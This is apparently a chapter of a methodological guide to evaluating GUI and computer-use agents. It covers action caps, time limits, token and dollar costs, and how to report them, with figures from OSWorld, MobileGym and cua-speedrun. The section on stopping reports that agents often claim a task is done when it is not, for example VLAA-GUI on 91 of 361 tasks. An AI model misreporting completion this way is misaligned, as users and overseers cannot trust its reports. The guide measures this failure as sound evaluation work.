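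### Reporting success at every cap

Since no single cap is right for every reader, an evaluator should report success as a curve, with the cap on the horizontal axis. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if run *j* of task *i* succeeded, as in the formula for the success rate, and let *t*ᵢⱼ be the number of actions after which the agent stopped. The success rate at cap *c* is

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} x_{ij}\,[t_{ij} \le c]\right)$$

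where the square bracket equals 1 if the agent stopped within *c* actions and 0 if it didn't. The twelve invented runs in the first section, with success meaning that the requested result is there, give these points on the curve:

| Cap | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 25% | 33% | 42% | 58% | 75% |

The curve is still rising at 100 actions, so a higher cap might well produce more successes. If it had been flat from 50 onwards, the evaluator could have lowered the cap to 50 without losing any successes.

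This formula gives no credit to a run that reached the right result but hasn't yet called finish. An evaluator who wants to credit such runs needs to check the state of the computer after each action, for example by saving a snapshot each time and running the checker on a copy. The copy is necessary because some checkers operate the application themselves. In one GIMP task that the openJiuwen Team describes, the checker exports the image through the program. The agent had edited and saved the file, but it lost the point because the export produced nothing.

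One long run per attempt can supply the whole curve if neither the model nor the harness uses the cap in any way.

The openJiuwen agent doesn't meet this condition, because it sees its remaining budget before every model call so that it can save and export its work before the budget runs out. With 60 actions left, it may keep improving a document that it would have saved at once with 10 left. Cutting off its 100-action run at 50 would therefore make it look worse than it would have been with a real cap of 50. The same problem arises if the prompt mentions the limit, or if a manager divides a fixed budget among its workers. The evaluator has to run all such agents separately at each cap.

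It is still unclear how much a budget notice changes an agent's behaviour. On 93 tasks that involve several applications, two of the openJiuwen agent's runs reached the cap with the notice. In two versions without it, three and seven runs did. But both versions also lacked reminders to save and warnings about repeated failures, and they kept a different number of screenshots, so the notice may explain little of the difference.

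Using separate runs for each cap also adds noise. When Han and colleagues raised the cap from 50 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash's score on office tasks fell from 69.2% to 64.9%. An agent with more time can spoil finished work, but luck is a more likely reason for much of the drop. A curve calculated from one set of runs with the formula above can't fall as the cap rises.

The average number of steps, which many papers publish, doesn't replace the curve. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi et al., 2026) reports averages for AndroidWorld that include failed runs. Qwen3-VL-8B took 11.2 steps on average and Gemini 3.6 Flash took 11.4, but Qwen completed 28% of the tasks and Gemini 59%. An agent can have a low average because it works efficiently or because it gives up early. With an added model that helps the agent choose among possible actions, Qwen's success rate rose to 40% and its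 average to 13.4 steps.

Chen and colleagues combine success and speed into one measure, EQA@50. A failed run scores zero, and a successful run scores higher the earlier it finishes within 50 rounds. This is convenient for ranking agents, but a reader limited to 20 rounds still needs the curve of success rate against rounds.

An evaluator who publishes a score for only one step limit must state that limit beside the score. Epoch AI charts *OSWorld 2.0* results at the default limit of 500 steps and includes each run's step limit in its downloadable data.

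### Stopping too early or too late

When the cap is generous, running out of actions does not cause most failures. In the CURA data, a set of recorded GUI-agent runs, only 6 of 71 failures reached the cap. In four of those six, the agent was stuck in a loop, so a higher cap would probably have helped at most two runs.

The most common failure is false completion, in which the agent reports that a task is done when it isn't. With a cap of 100 actions, VLAA-GUI running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this on 91 of 361 tasks. These were 92% of its failures, and about eight tasks failed in some other way, so a higher cap could have raised its success rate by only about two percentage points.

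VLAA-GUI made those 91 false claims even with a planner meant to prevent them, and 105 without it. The planner lists what should be visible on the screen when the task is complete, and a separate judge model has to agree before the run can end. In one task, the agent had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one of the two master slides, the templates that control the layout, and tried to finish. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey. The agent changed the second master slide and tried again, and the judge rejected that because the file wasn't saved.

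Published rates of false completion use different denominators. Sonnet's 91 false completions are 25% of all tasks and 92% of the failures. In *MobileGym*, the rate ranges from 16% to 40% of all runs across nine models. A low rate isn't a sign of good judgement. The weakest model, which completed only 9% of the tasks, had the lowest rate, and an agent that never calls `finish` would have a rate of zero.

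Late stopping is the opposite error, in which the agent reaches the goal but continues until the cap. It is usually rarer, and *MobileGym* found it in less than 1% of runs for every model. In *MobileBench-OL*, the rate on the 310 basic tasks was 7.4% for UI-TARS, a model trained to operate interfaces, and zero for the agent Mobile-Agent-V2.

Whether late stopping counts as failure depends on how the evaluator ends a run. *MobileBench-OL* requires the agent to meet all the conditions and then declare the task complete. Under that rule, UI-TARS succeeded on 46.8% of the basic tasks and Mobile-Agent-V2 on 46.5%. If the evaluator had ended each run as soon as the conditions were met, UI-TARS would have scored 54.2% and Mobile-Agent-V2 would still have scored 46.5%. All of Mobile-Agent-V2's failures on these tasks were false completions, so a higher action cap would not have helped it either.

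Ending a run at the first state that passes gives the agent help that no user can provide, because the checker decides for it when to stop. It also credits results that don't last. An agent might switch on dark mode, then press the same button again and switch it off. The checker would pass this run after the first press, even though the user would end up without dark mode. The rule also doesn't work for impossible tasks, where the agent is supposed to say that the task can't be done, because no state of the computer shows that it has said so. Of OSWorld's 50 operating system and GIMP tasks, 14 are impossible.

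Many desktop evaluations use a rule between these two and judge the final state regardless of how the run ended. One of the openJiuwen agent's runs reached the 100-action cap and still passed. The rule is fair to an agent that finishes its work on the last permitted action, but the result doesn't show whether an agent kept acting after the task was done.

The main score should count a run as a success only if the agent stops by itself, since someone who hands over a task needs to know when it is finished. The share of runs that passed at any point is a useful second figure. A large gap between the two means the agent can often do the work but fails to detect when it is done, or spoils the result afterwards.

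Ending a run as soon as the agent starts to loop saves money but is risky, because repetition is sometimes correct. One *MobileBench-OL* task asks for a smaller font, and the agent has to press the same button several times. It is safer to check for repeated actions that don't visibly change the screen, but even then, ending the run would take away the agent's chance to recover. When an agent repeats itself this way, VLAA-GUI makes it try another method, which added 4.2 points with Gemini 3 Flash at a cap of 50 actions and 1.8 points at 100.

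## Limiting and measuring time

A cap on actions does not limit how long a run lasts, because some agents take much longer over each action than others. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 50 OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5V Turbo each averaged between 19 and 22 actions per task, but their average times were 90, 127 and 752 seconds, respectively. Astra and Gemini ran at low reasoning effort, and GLM ran with reasoning switched off. The action counts don't show that a user would wait about eight times as long for GLM as for Astra.

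Actions can also slow down during a run. Many harnesses send the model a record of all earlier steps with each new request, so requests get longer and take more time to process. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. One successful run of 50 steps lasted more than 40 minutes.

A time limit is fairer than an action cap when someone is waiting for the result, or when agents work so differently that no unit of action suits them all. It covers the zooms, shell commands and calls to other models that an action count may leave out, and if an agent runs four workers in parallel, all four have to finish within the same hour. An action cap is better for comparing what models can do regardless of how fast their providers run them.

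### One hour and no action limit

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits agents only by time. Agents play six puzzle games in a browser and have 3,600 seconds for each of 16 objectives, most of which are chains of three to ten levels. A person needed 45 clicks and drags for the shortest objective and 2,500 for the longest, so no single action cap would have suited both. The clock keeps running while the agent navigates, waits, reasons or retries a failed request.

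Ten general-purpose models made 160 runs using only the mouse and keyboard. They completed the objective in 84 runs, gave up in 35 and ran out of time in 41. In 15 of those 41, the agent had solved a level in the final 15 minutes, so it was probably still making progress.

The length of the time budget also affected the ranking. After 15 minutes, GPT-5.6 Terra had completed 53.6% of the levels and Qwen3.8 Flash 31.5%. By the end of the hour, Qwen was ahead, with 67.2% to Terra's 61.3%. Terra had given up in all nine of its unsuccessful runs, while Qwen kept playing.

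Four open-weight models accounted for 32 of the 41 timeouts. On levels it solved, a typical call to one of them, Kimi K3, took 26 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds across all ten models. Because the providers encrypt the reasoning, Zhang, Lu and colleagues could not separate time spent reasoning from delays at the provider. A pure time budget therefore tests the model and its hosting together.

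### When the timer starts and stops

The timer should start when the agent receives the instruction and stop when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. Aggarwal and colleagues use this interval, which excludes creating the virtual machine, preparing the task, starting the agent, waiting for a free slot and checking the result. The agent does none of this work, and some of it is slow. LibreOffice, for example, can take a minute to launch for the first time, and counting that minute would add two thirds to Astra's average of 90 seconds.

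Small differences in when the clock starts can matter on short tasks. In *LongPuzzleBench*, the clock for the general-purpose models starts only when the agent requests its first screenshot, so the model call before that isn't timed. This hardly affects an hour-long budget, but the untimed call could be a noticeable share of a 90-second task.

The total time *t* of a run has three parts:

$$t = m + e + w$$

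Here *m* is the time spent on model requests and the harness's own processing, *e* is the time the environment takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, and *w* is the time the agent chose to wait, for example for a page to load. For Astra at low effort the averages were 75.7, 12.7 and 1.1 seconds. (If several workers run at once, their parts overlap and no longer add up to the total.)

The evaluator largely determines *e*. OSWorld's standard software pauses for two seconds after every action so that the application can respond. An agent that sends 20 separate actions therefore spends 40 seconds in pauses, however fast the model and the application are.

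### Why wall-clock time can be unfair

Wall-clock (elapsed) time also includes delays unrelated to the agent. A provider's servers may be busy, and two providers can run the same open-weight model at different speeds. The evaluator's own machines matter too. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a post from Anthropic, reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks for agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the machine settings with the most and least computing resources.

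Evaluators often cause delays by running many tasks in parallel. Providers limit how many requests they accept, and the harness usually waits longer after each rejection. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, too many parallel connections can lead to waits of several minutes. Suppose an agent needs 200 seconds of work and has a limit of 300. If the provider rejects one request five times, with waits of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds, the run needs 324 seconds and fails, although a user running that agent alone would have had the result in 200.

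Using the same kind of machine for every run removes part of the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues run every desktop on the same cloud service with the same set-up, and run any models they host themselves on one type of graphics processor. An evaluator can also time a few tasks on their own, then time them again with all the parallel runs going. If the tasks take longer the second time, there are too many parallel runs.

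Measuring working time and clock time separately helps with retries. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has a "working limit" that excludes time spent queueing, being refused by a provider or waiting for a person's approval. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives an example of a run limited to 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time. The clock limit is necessary because Inspect does not count background work that continues during a wait, so a run can last much longer than its working time. Users also encounter some retries, so the evaluator should publish both times. For web agents, *WABER*, a Microsoft project, measures speed through a network proxy, which requires no changes to the agent or the benchmark.

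Another remedy is to assume that every model generates text at the same rate. Aggarwal and colleagues assume 100 tokens (word fragments) per second and add the resulting generation time to the recorded environment time. Astra at low effort generated 1,579 tokens per task, so its adjusted time is 13.8 seconds of environment time plus 15.8 seconds of generation, or 29.6 seconds. Claude Opus 5 at low effort had a slightly shorter measured time than Astra (86 seconds versus 90), but its adjusted time is longer because it generated more tokens.

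This adjustment ignores the time a model takes to read its input. In the agent that Abhyankar and colleagues studied, most of the delay in planning and reflection calls came from reading long prompts. An agent that makes many calls with long histories therefore looks faster at a common token rate than it would be on any real server. The adjusted figure is useful alongside the measured time but can't replace it.

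Repeated timing shows how much the remaining delays vary. Over five runs of the 50 tasks, Astra's mean time ranged from 86 to 92 seconds. Runs close together can miss a provider's slow days, so it is better to spread them over several days and alternate between the agents.

### The cua-speedrun study

Aggarwal and colleagues measured their timings with cua-speedrun, a platform they built to compare the speed, cost and scores of GUI agents. They tested 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on OSWorld and 21 on *OSWorld 2.0*. The deadline was 11 hours per task because they wanted to measure time rather than limit it. All averages include failed runs.

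To save time, the team chose 50 of the 295 OSWorld tasks that need no live internet service. It described each task by how nine agents had scored on it, then searched for a subset with nearly the same mix of score patterns as the full set. To test the method, the team left out one agent at a time, chose tasks using the other eight and predicted the missing agent's result. The average error was 2.2 percentage points in score and 31 seconds in mean time. With 49 or 51 tasks the score error was over four points, so the low error at 50 is probably partly luck. The chosen tasks took 15% of the full set's running time.

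The table gives some of the OSWorld results, with the average price of the model calls for one task.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Mean time | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low, simple harness | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
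| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |

The first four rows are on the Pareto frontier for score and time, so no other agent was faster without scoring lower. Gemini misses it by 0.3 seconds, far less than the variation between repeated runs. On score and price, Gemini beats Opus and both versions of Astra. No open-weight model is on the frontier for either time or price. Slow hosting can't fully explain Kimi's position, because its 10,435 tokens per task would take 104 seconds even at the common rate.

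On the longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, every configuration on the frontier for score and time was Astra's. At high effort, Astra scored 75.0% in 914 seconds for $7.39. At extra high effort, it scored 1.9 points more but took 35% longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, which had tied for the best OSWorld score, scored only 35.3%. At medium effort, Flash scored 59.9% for $2.91 but took 2,052 seconds. Evaluators therefore can't safely choose an effort setting on short tasks and use it for long ones.

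#### More reasoning, less time

Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort cut its mean time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised its score by 24 points. The model wrote more than twice as many tokens but made 33 calls per task instead of 56. Total time averaged between eight and nine seconds per call at both settings, so fewer calls accounted for almost all of the saving. At low effort the agent kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations.

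This doesn't always happen. Going from low to medium effort doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's time on OSWorld, from 127 to 250 seconds, without changing its score. Averages that include failures can also hide how reasoning affects tasks the agent can complete. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore compared effort settings on the 13 *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that Astra completed at every setting. Astra took 792 seconds at low effort, 753 at medium and 1,132 at extra high, so reasoning beyond medium effort only added time on these tasks.

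#### One action per reply

Astra normally sends several actions in one reply. When the team allowed only one action between screenshots, Astra's score at extra high effort stayed at 91.6%, but its mean time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. It performed fewer actions, 16.5 instead of 19.9, but it had to stop for a screenshot and another decision after each one, so the number of rounds rose from 7.1 to 16.5. An evaluator who looked only at the action count would have judged the slower version more efficient.

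Batching helps only if the model can plan several actions correctly without seeing the result of each one. At maximum effort, Kimi K3's time fell from 606 to 444 seconds and its score rose by four points when the harness let it batch tool calls. At high effort, the same change increased its time from 305 to 358 seconds and lowered its score by two points.

#### Faster screenshots, slower tasks

The team also removed the fixed pauses and sped up the delivery of screenshots. Astra at low effort then took longer to finish its tasks:

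| Average per task | Standard | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and harness | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
| Waits the agent requested | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Rest of the environment time | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Rounds of actions | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The environment took 12 seconds less, but the model and harness took 18 seconds more. Screenshots now often arrived before the application had responded, as with the Save As dialog in the first section, so the agent had to take another. Each extra screenshot required another model call, which takes far longer than the pause it replaced. A wait of a tenth of a second would have been enough in that case, but current models rarely use waits that short.

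The result is fairly solid for this one model and setting. The team ran each version five times, and the slowest standard run (92 seconds) was faster than the fastest run with quick screenshots (94 seconds). The scores were almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.4%.

Most of the other cua-speedrun figures come from a single pass through the tasks, so differences of a few seconds or a couple of points mean little. The times and prices also depend on how providers were running their models during testing, and providers can change both quickly. The team did not test every model with every harness and effort setting, so an untested combination might belong on the frontier.

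### Where the delay arises, and how many steps people need

Abhyankar and colleagues measured how an older agent, Agent S2 with GPT-4.1, spent its time on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took between 75% and 94% of the time, depending on the application. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions together usually took 2% to 5%. When the agent also used an accessibility tree, generating it took between 3 and 26 seconds. Newer agents divide their time similarly. In the cua-speedrun results above, the model and harness account for 85% of Astra's time.

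Since model calls take most of the time, unnecessary steps slow an agent down considerably. To find out how many steps the tasks need, two computer science students wrote a short sequence of actions for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, checked each other's work and carried out every sequence on the test machine. One version of each sequence lists every action separately, and the other groups actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again. Spreadsheet tasks need 13.6 separate actions on average but only 5.9 groups.

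Abhyankar and colleagues then examined the published runs of 16 agents and concluded that the leading ones took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. They also weighted each success by its efficiency, so a task done in twice the necessary steps earned half a point. The score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 28.2% when they compared its steps with the separate actions, and to 17.4% with the groups.

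The students worked out their routes in advance, so the routes contain no wrong turns. A person seeing the task for the first time would usually need more steps, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between agents and ordinary users. The agents also date from early 2025 or before. The published human time for the original OSWorld is 112 seconds per task, and several agents in cua-speedrun now average less than that on their 50 tasks.

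### Choosing a timeout from a pilot

A timeout should stop runs that are making no progress without stopping many that would have succeeded. Terminal-Bench chose its current limit by first running tasks with far more time and computing power than they seemed to need, then looking for a setting that didn't affect the scores. The limit is now eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

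Evaluators of GUI agents can use pilot runs on the development set to choose a timeout. The pilot should include the slowest agent in the comparison as well as the strongest, because a limit based only on fast agents will cut off the slow one. Suppose 40 pilot runs have a limit of two hours, and 30 of them succeed: 27 within 10 minutes, two between 15 and 18 minutes, and one after 26 minutes. A 15-minute timeout would turn three successes into failures and lower the success rate from 75% to 67.5%. A 30-minute timeout would preserve all 30 successes, but 45 minutes leaves room for days when the provider responds slowly.

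Individual operations need their own time limits. In an example from UK AISI, a run is limited to 15 minutes and each shell command to three, so that one hung command can't use up the whole run.

If short deadlines matter to users, the evaluator can test several. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests data-science agents, uses limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because producing a quick first result and improving it over time are different abilities. The evaluator doesn't always need a separate run for each limit. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored the same recorded attempts at 17 lower time limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it came too late. As with action caps, rescoring works only if the agent doesn't know its limit. For agents told how long to work, *AgentTime* (2026) makes a fresh run for each requested duration and gives the agent a clock it can check.

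### Reporting runs that reached the time limit

The evaluator first has to decide whether a run that reaches the time limit can still pass. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench, grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs pass. *TML-Bench* counts a late run as a timeout even if the agent has produced a file to submit. The stricter rule suits the main score for the same reason it does with action caps, and passes among timed-out runs can go in a separate column.

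Evaluations should report the number of timeouts beside each agent's score. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could do with more time. Reporting how many actions remained also helps. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on models of electrical power grids, does this for every timeout. The time and action limits are roughly in balance if most timed-out runs had nearly used up their actions, but the time limit was the main constraint if those runs had most of their actions left.

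Leaving timed-out runs out of the average makes an agent look faster than it is. For example, suppose agent A has a limit of 20 minutes per run. It finishes eight of ten runs in an average of 5 minutes and reaches the limit in the other two. Agent B finishes all ten of its runs in an average of 7 minutes. A looks faster if its timed-out runs are left out, but counting them as 20 minutes each raises its average to 8 minutes.

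| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that reached the limit | 2 | 0 |
| Mean over finished runs only | 5 min | 7 min |
| Mean with timed-out runs counted as 20 minutes | 8 min | 7 min |

Agent A looks faster only because its two longest runs are missing. Even the mean of 8 minutes, which counts each of them as 20 minutes, is a lower bound. If each would have needed 45 minutes, the mean would be 13. The median over all ten runs is 5.5 minutes however long those two would have lasted, but it doesn't show how long the slowest runs take. *AlphaDiana* keeps failed and timed-out attempts in its figures and reports the mean, the median and the 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten runs end. Agent A's 90th percentile is unknown because two of its ten runs were cut off, so the evaluator could report only that one run in five lasts at least 20 minutes.

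An agent that gives up early gets a better mean time over all runs, just as it gets a better average step count. In *LongPuzzleBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 10 of its 16 objectives after a median of seven minutes, so its average time looks very good. Evaluators can avoid this problem by plotting the previous section's success curve against minutes instead of actions, because a failed run adds nothing to the curve, however quickly it ended.

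## Counting tokens and money

An agent can stay within its action and time limits and still score higher because its builders spent more money on it, for example by adding a second model to check the first or by running each task five times and keeping the best result. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that agent evaluations must control for cost. A language model's output is partly random, so a second call can succeed where the first failed. They cite AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, whose accuracy rose from nearly zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Beating a single model call therefore proves little about an elaborate agent that makes 20 calls per task, and the agent should instead be compared with a simple method that can spend the same amount.

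### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor and colleagues tested this in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They compared three published agents, which debug their code, explore alternatives or reflect on their mistakes, with three simple baselines. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

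| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB, the best of the published agents, matched the warming baseline's score but cost more than twice as much. LATS cost over 50 times as much as warming and scored lower. The papers that introduced these agents did not compare them with such baselines, so readers could easily have credited the gains to planning and reflection. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether those techniques help on harder programming tasks.

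Retrying is harder for GUI agents than on HumanEval, where the example tests show when to try again. Office tasks rarely come with tests, and agents often report success when they have failed. A second attempt may also start from whatever the first one left behind, so an agent that retries a purchase might buy the item twice. A cheap baseline for a GUI agent therefore usually needs a judge model to decide when to retry and a way to restore the starting state.

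In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the same group (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) later measured costs on a much larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and cost on only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, but a very cheap model can reach the frontier with a low score if no other model costs less. On Online Mind2Web, the SeeAct agent with GPT-5 cost $171 and the Browser-Use agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

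Those models are now old, but models with similar scores can still differ greatly in price, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra did in the OSWorld tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

### Building the bill

Providers charge for tokens at several rates. Input tokens include the instructions, tool definitions, run history and screenshots, with larger screenshots usually taking more tokens. Output tokens include the model's reasoning, even when the provider hides it, so the evaluator should take the counts from the provider's usage records.

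An agent sends much of the same text again at every step, and the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged part, which is called cached input. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this can reduce the price of that part to about a tenth, but the discount varies a lot. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that one vendor charged 28.7% of the full input price for cached tokens and another charged 3.3%.

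Suppose an agent makes 20 calls. Its instructions take up 5,000 tokens, each screenshot adds 1,500 and each reply adds 500, including reasoning. Everything stays in the history. At invented but plausible prices, the bill is:

| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, not cached | 44,500 | $2.00 | $0.09 |
| Input, cached | 465,500 | $0.20 | $0.09 |
| Output, including reasoning | 10,000 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
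| Total | 520,000 | | $0.28 |

Without caching, the same run would cost $1.12. Because each call repeats the whole history, a run of 40 calls would use about 3.6 times as much input as a run of 20.

Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. A harness that deletes the oldest screenshot at every step, perhaps to save tokens, changes the prompt near its beginning, so the provider charges full price for everything after that point. An evaluator who sees an unexpectedly high bill should check the share of cached input first. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a study of 500 agent sessions, caching significantly reduced costs for all four models tested.

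The harness also affects cost in other ways. Liu and Han ran coding agents built from seven models and three harnesses. With some models, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much, without a detectable gain in success. A short prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used more tokens overall. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 combinations of model and harness, also reports that cost varied with the harness as much as the score did, although it counts only one run per task.

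#### Helper models and sub-agents

An agent may use helper models to plan, locate buttons or choose between attempts. Each model has its own price, so the evaluator should record tokens separately for each one. The total should include sub-agents' tokens even if the step limit doesn't count their steps. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which tests GUI agents that work in parallel, adds up the tokens of the planner and all the workers, but its step count includes only the worker with the most steps in each round and leaves out the planner's calls. Adding workers can therefore reduce the step count while increasing the cost.

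#### Memory built before the test

Some agents explore an application or study earlier tasks before the test, which also costs money. Chen and colleagues count this work in "lifecycle tokens per solved task", which divides all the tokens used for building memory, running tasks and failed attempts by the number of tasks solved. Their agent used 0.77 million tokens per solved task. They could give only lower bounds for two rival agents, 1.1 and 1.5 million, because the surviving records left out the exploration.

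Whether preparation pays off depends on how often people will use the agent. If preparation costs *F*, each run costs *v* and there are *n* runs, the average cost is *v* + *F*/*n*. In one experiment in *AI Agents That Matter*, extra spending on tuning a question-answering agent paid for itself after about 1,350 tasks. A test of 100 tasks would have made the tuned agent look more expensive than it would be in regular use, so an evaluator should publish *F* and *v* separately.

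#### Machine time

The agent's desktop or browser runs on a rented machine, and an open-weight model that the evaluator hosts also needs graphics processors. Liu and Han gave no money figures for the two models they hosted because those models had no list price. An evaluator can instead divide the processors' rent by the number of tasks they handled, but the result depends on how busy the processors were.

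Reports should list grading costs separately, because they are not part of running the agent. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges some of the outcomes and simulates a user who answers the agent's questions. A buyer of the agent would not pay for either, but may well have to pay someone to check the agent's work.

### Why to publish both tokens and dollars

Token counts are hard to compare across models because providers split text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model usually costs more than one from a small model. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 output tokens per task, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's 150,000, but cost about three quarters as much ($25.5 per task against $33.6). The choice of unit can also change which models look efficient. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three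 of eight benchmarks, but for accuracy and dollars in only one.

Dollar figures are easier to compare, but they go out of date. OpenAI's o3 model now costs 80% less than at its release, so anyone reading an old result would overestimate its current cost fivefold. Providers may also discount bulk requests, and companies may charge different prices for the same open-weight model.

The evaluator should publish four token counts for each model: uncached input, cached input, output and, where the provider reports it, the reasoning part of the output. The evaluator should also publish the dollar total, the prices used and their date, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, for example, uses prices from 24 September 2025.

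### Cost per task, per success and per additional success

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks once. Agent A succeeds on 60% at $0.50 per task, and agent B succeeds on 66% at $2.00 per task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | $50 | $200 |
| Successes | 60 | 66 |
| Cost per task | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost per success | $0.83 | $3.03 |

Cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successes, so it includes the money spent on failures. B costs $150 more than A and succeeds on six more tasks, so the cost of each additional success is

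$$\frac{200-50}{66-60} = \$25$$

A is the better choice unless a failed task costs the buyer more than $25 to put right. The average cost of $3.03 doesn't show how expensive B's extra successes are.

Each measure has its weaknesses. Cost per task, like mean time, favours an agent that gives up early. Cost per success can favour an agent that rarely succeeds, as these results from *OSWorld 2.0* show (the last column is calculated from the others):

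| Model | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.4 | $52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.5 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | $33.6 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | $72.4 | $351 |

MiniMax M3 has by far the lowest cost per success, at $52, but it left 103 of the 108 tasks unfinished. Most of its failures were probably on tasks it can't do at all, so $52 is not the price of getting any given task done.

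*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a correct solution separately for each problem. If one attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, the expected cost is *C*/*R*, provided the attempts are independent. The cost is infinite for a problem the model never solves. If an attempt costs $1 and an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, dividing total cost by total successes gives $2 per success. But repeating each task until it succeeds would cost an expected $1.11 for the first and $10 for the second, an average of $5.56.

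Erol and colleagues also compare the cost of using models with the cost of hiring a qualified person, who they assume gets nearly everything right. A person needs 1.6 hours for the median *OSWorld 2.0* task, which costs $64 at an assumed $40 per hour. At $351 per success, an agent costs more than five times as much. The real gap is probably larger, because agents succeed mostly on the shorter tasks, which a person could also do for less.

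The cost of each additional success is the least stable of these measures, because the number of additional successes it divides by may be small. Going from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 in the table costs about $1,600 per additional success. But the gap of 2.4 points is fewer than three tasks, and a rerun could easily double or remove it. In the example with agents A and B, a true gap of two tasks instead of six would raise the figure from $25 to $75. If the gap could plausibly be zero, the evaluator should publish the figure only with a range.

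#### The Pareto frontier

A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, because A is cheaper and B succeeds more often. A third agent that succeeded on 58% of the tasks at $0.80 would be off it, because A is better on both measures. Plotting the frontier lets buyers with different budgets choose between agents, but a more expensive agent can be on it whether its success rate is half a percentage point higher or 20 points higher.

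Some evaluators, such as Kapoor and colleagues, draw a stricter frontier that also excludes an agent if a random mix of two others would do better. Compared only with each other, all four models in the *OSWorld 2.0* table are on the ordinary frontier for full completion and cost. But randomly sending 74% of the tasks to Opus 4.7 and the rest to MiniMax M3 would cost the same as GPT-5.5 and complete about 14.7% of the tasks instead of 13.0%, so GPT-5.5 is off the stricter frontier. Evaluators should state which frontier their chart shows.

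### Charging for several attempts

As with actions, the evaluator has to count every attempt at a task, and the bill also includes any model that chooses between them. (This also applies to pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if any of *k* runs succeeds.)

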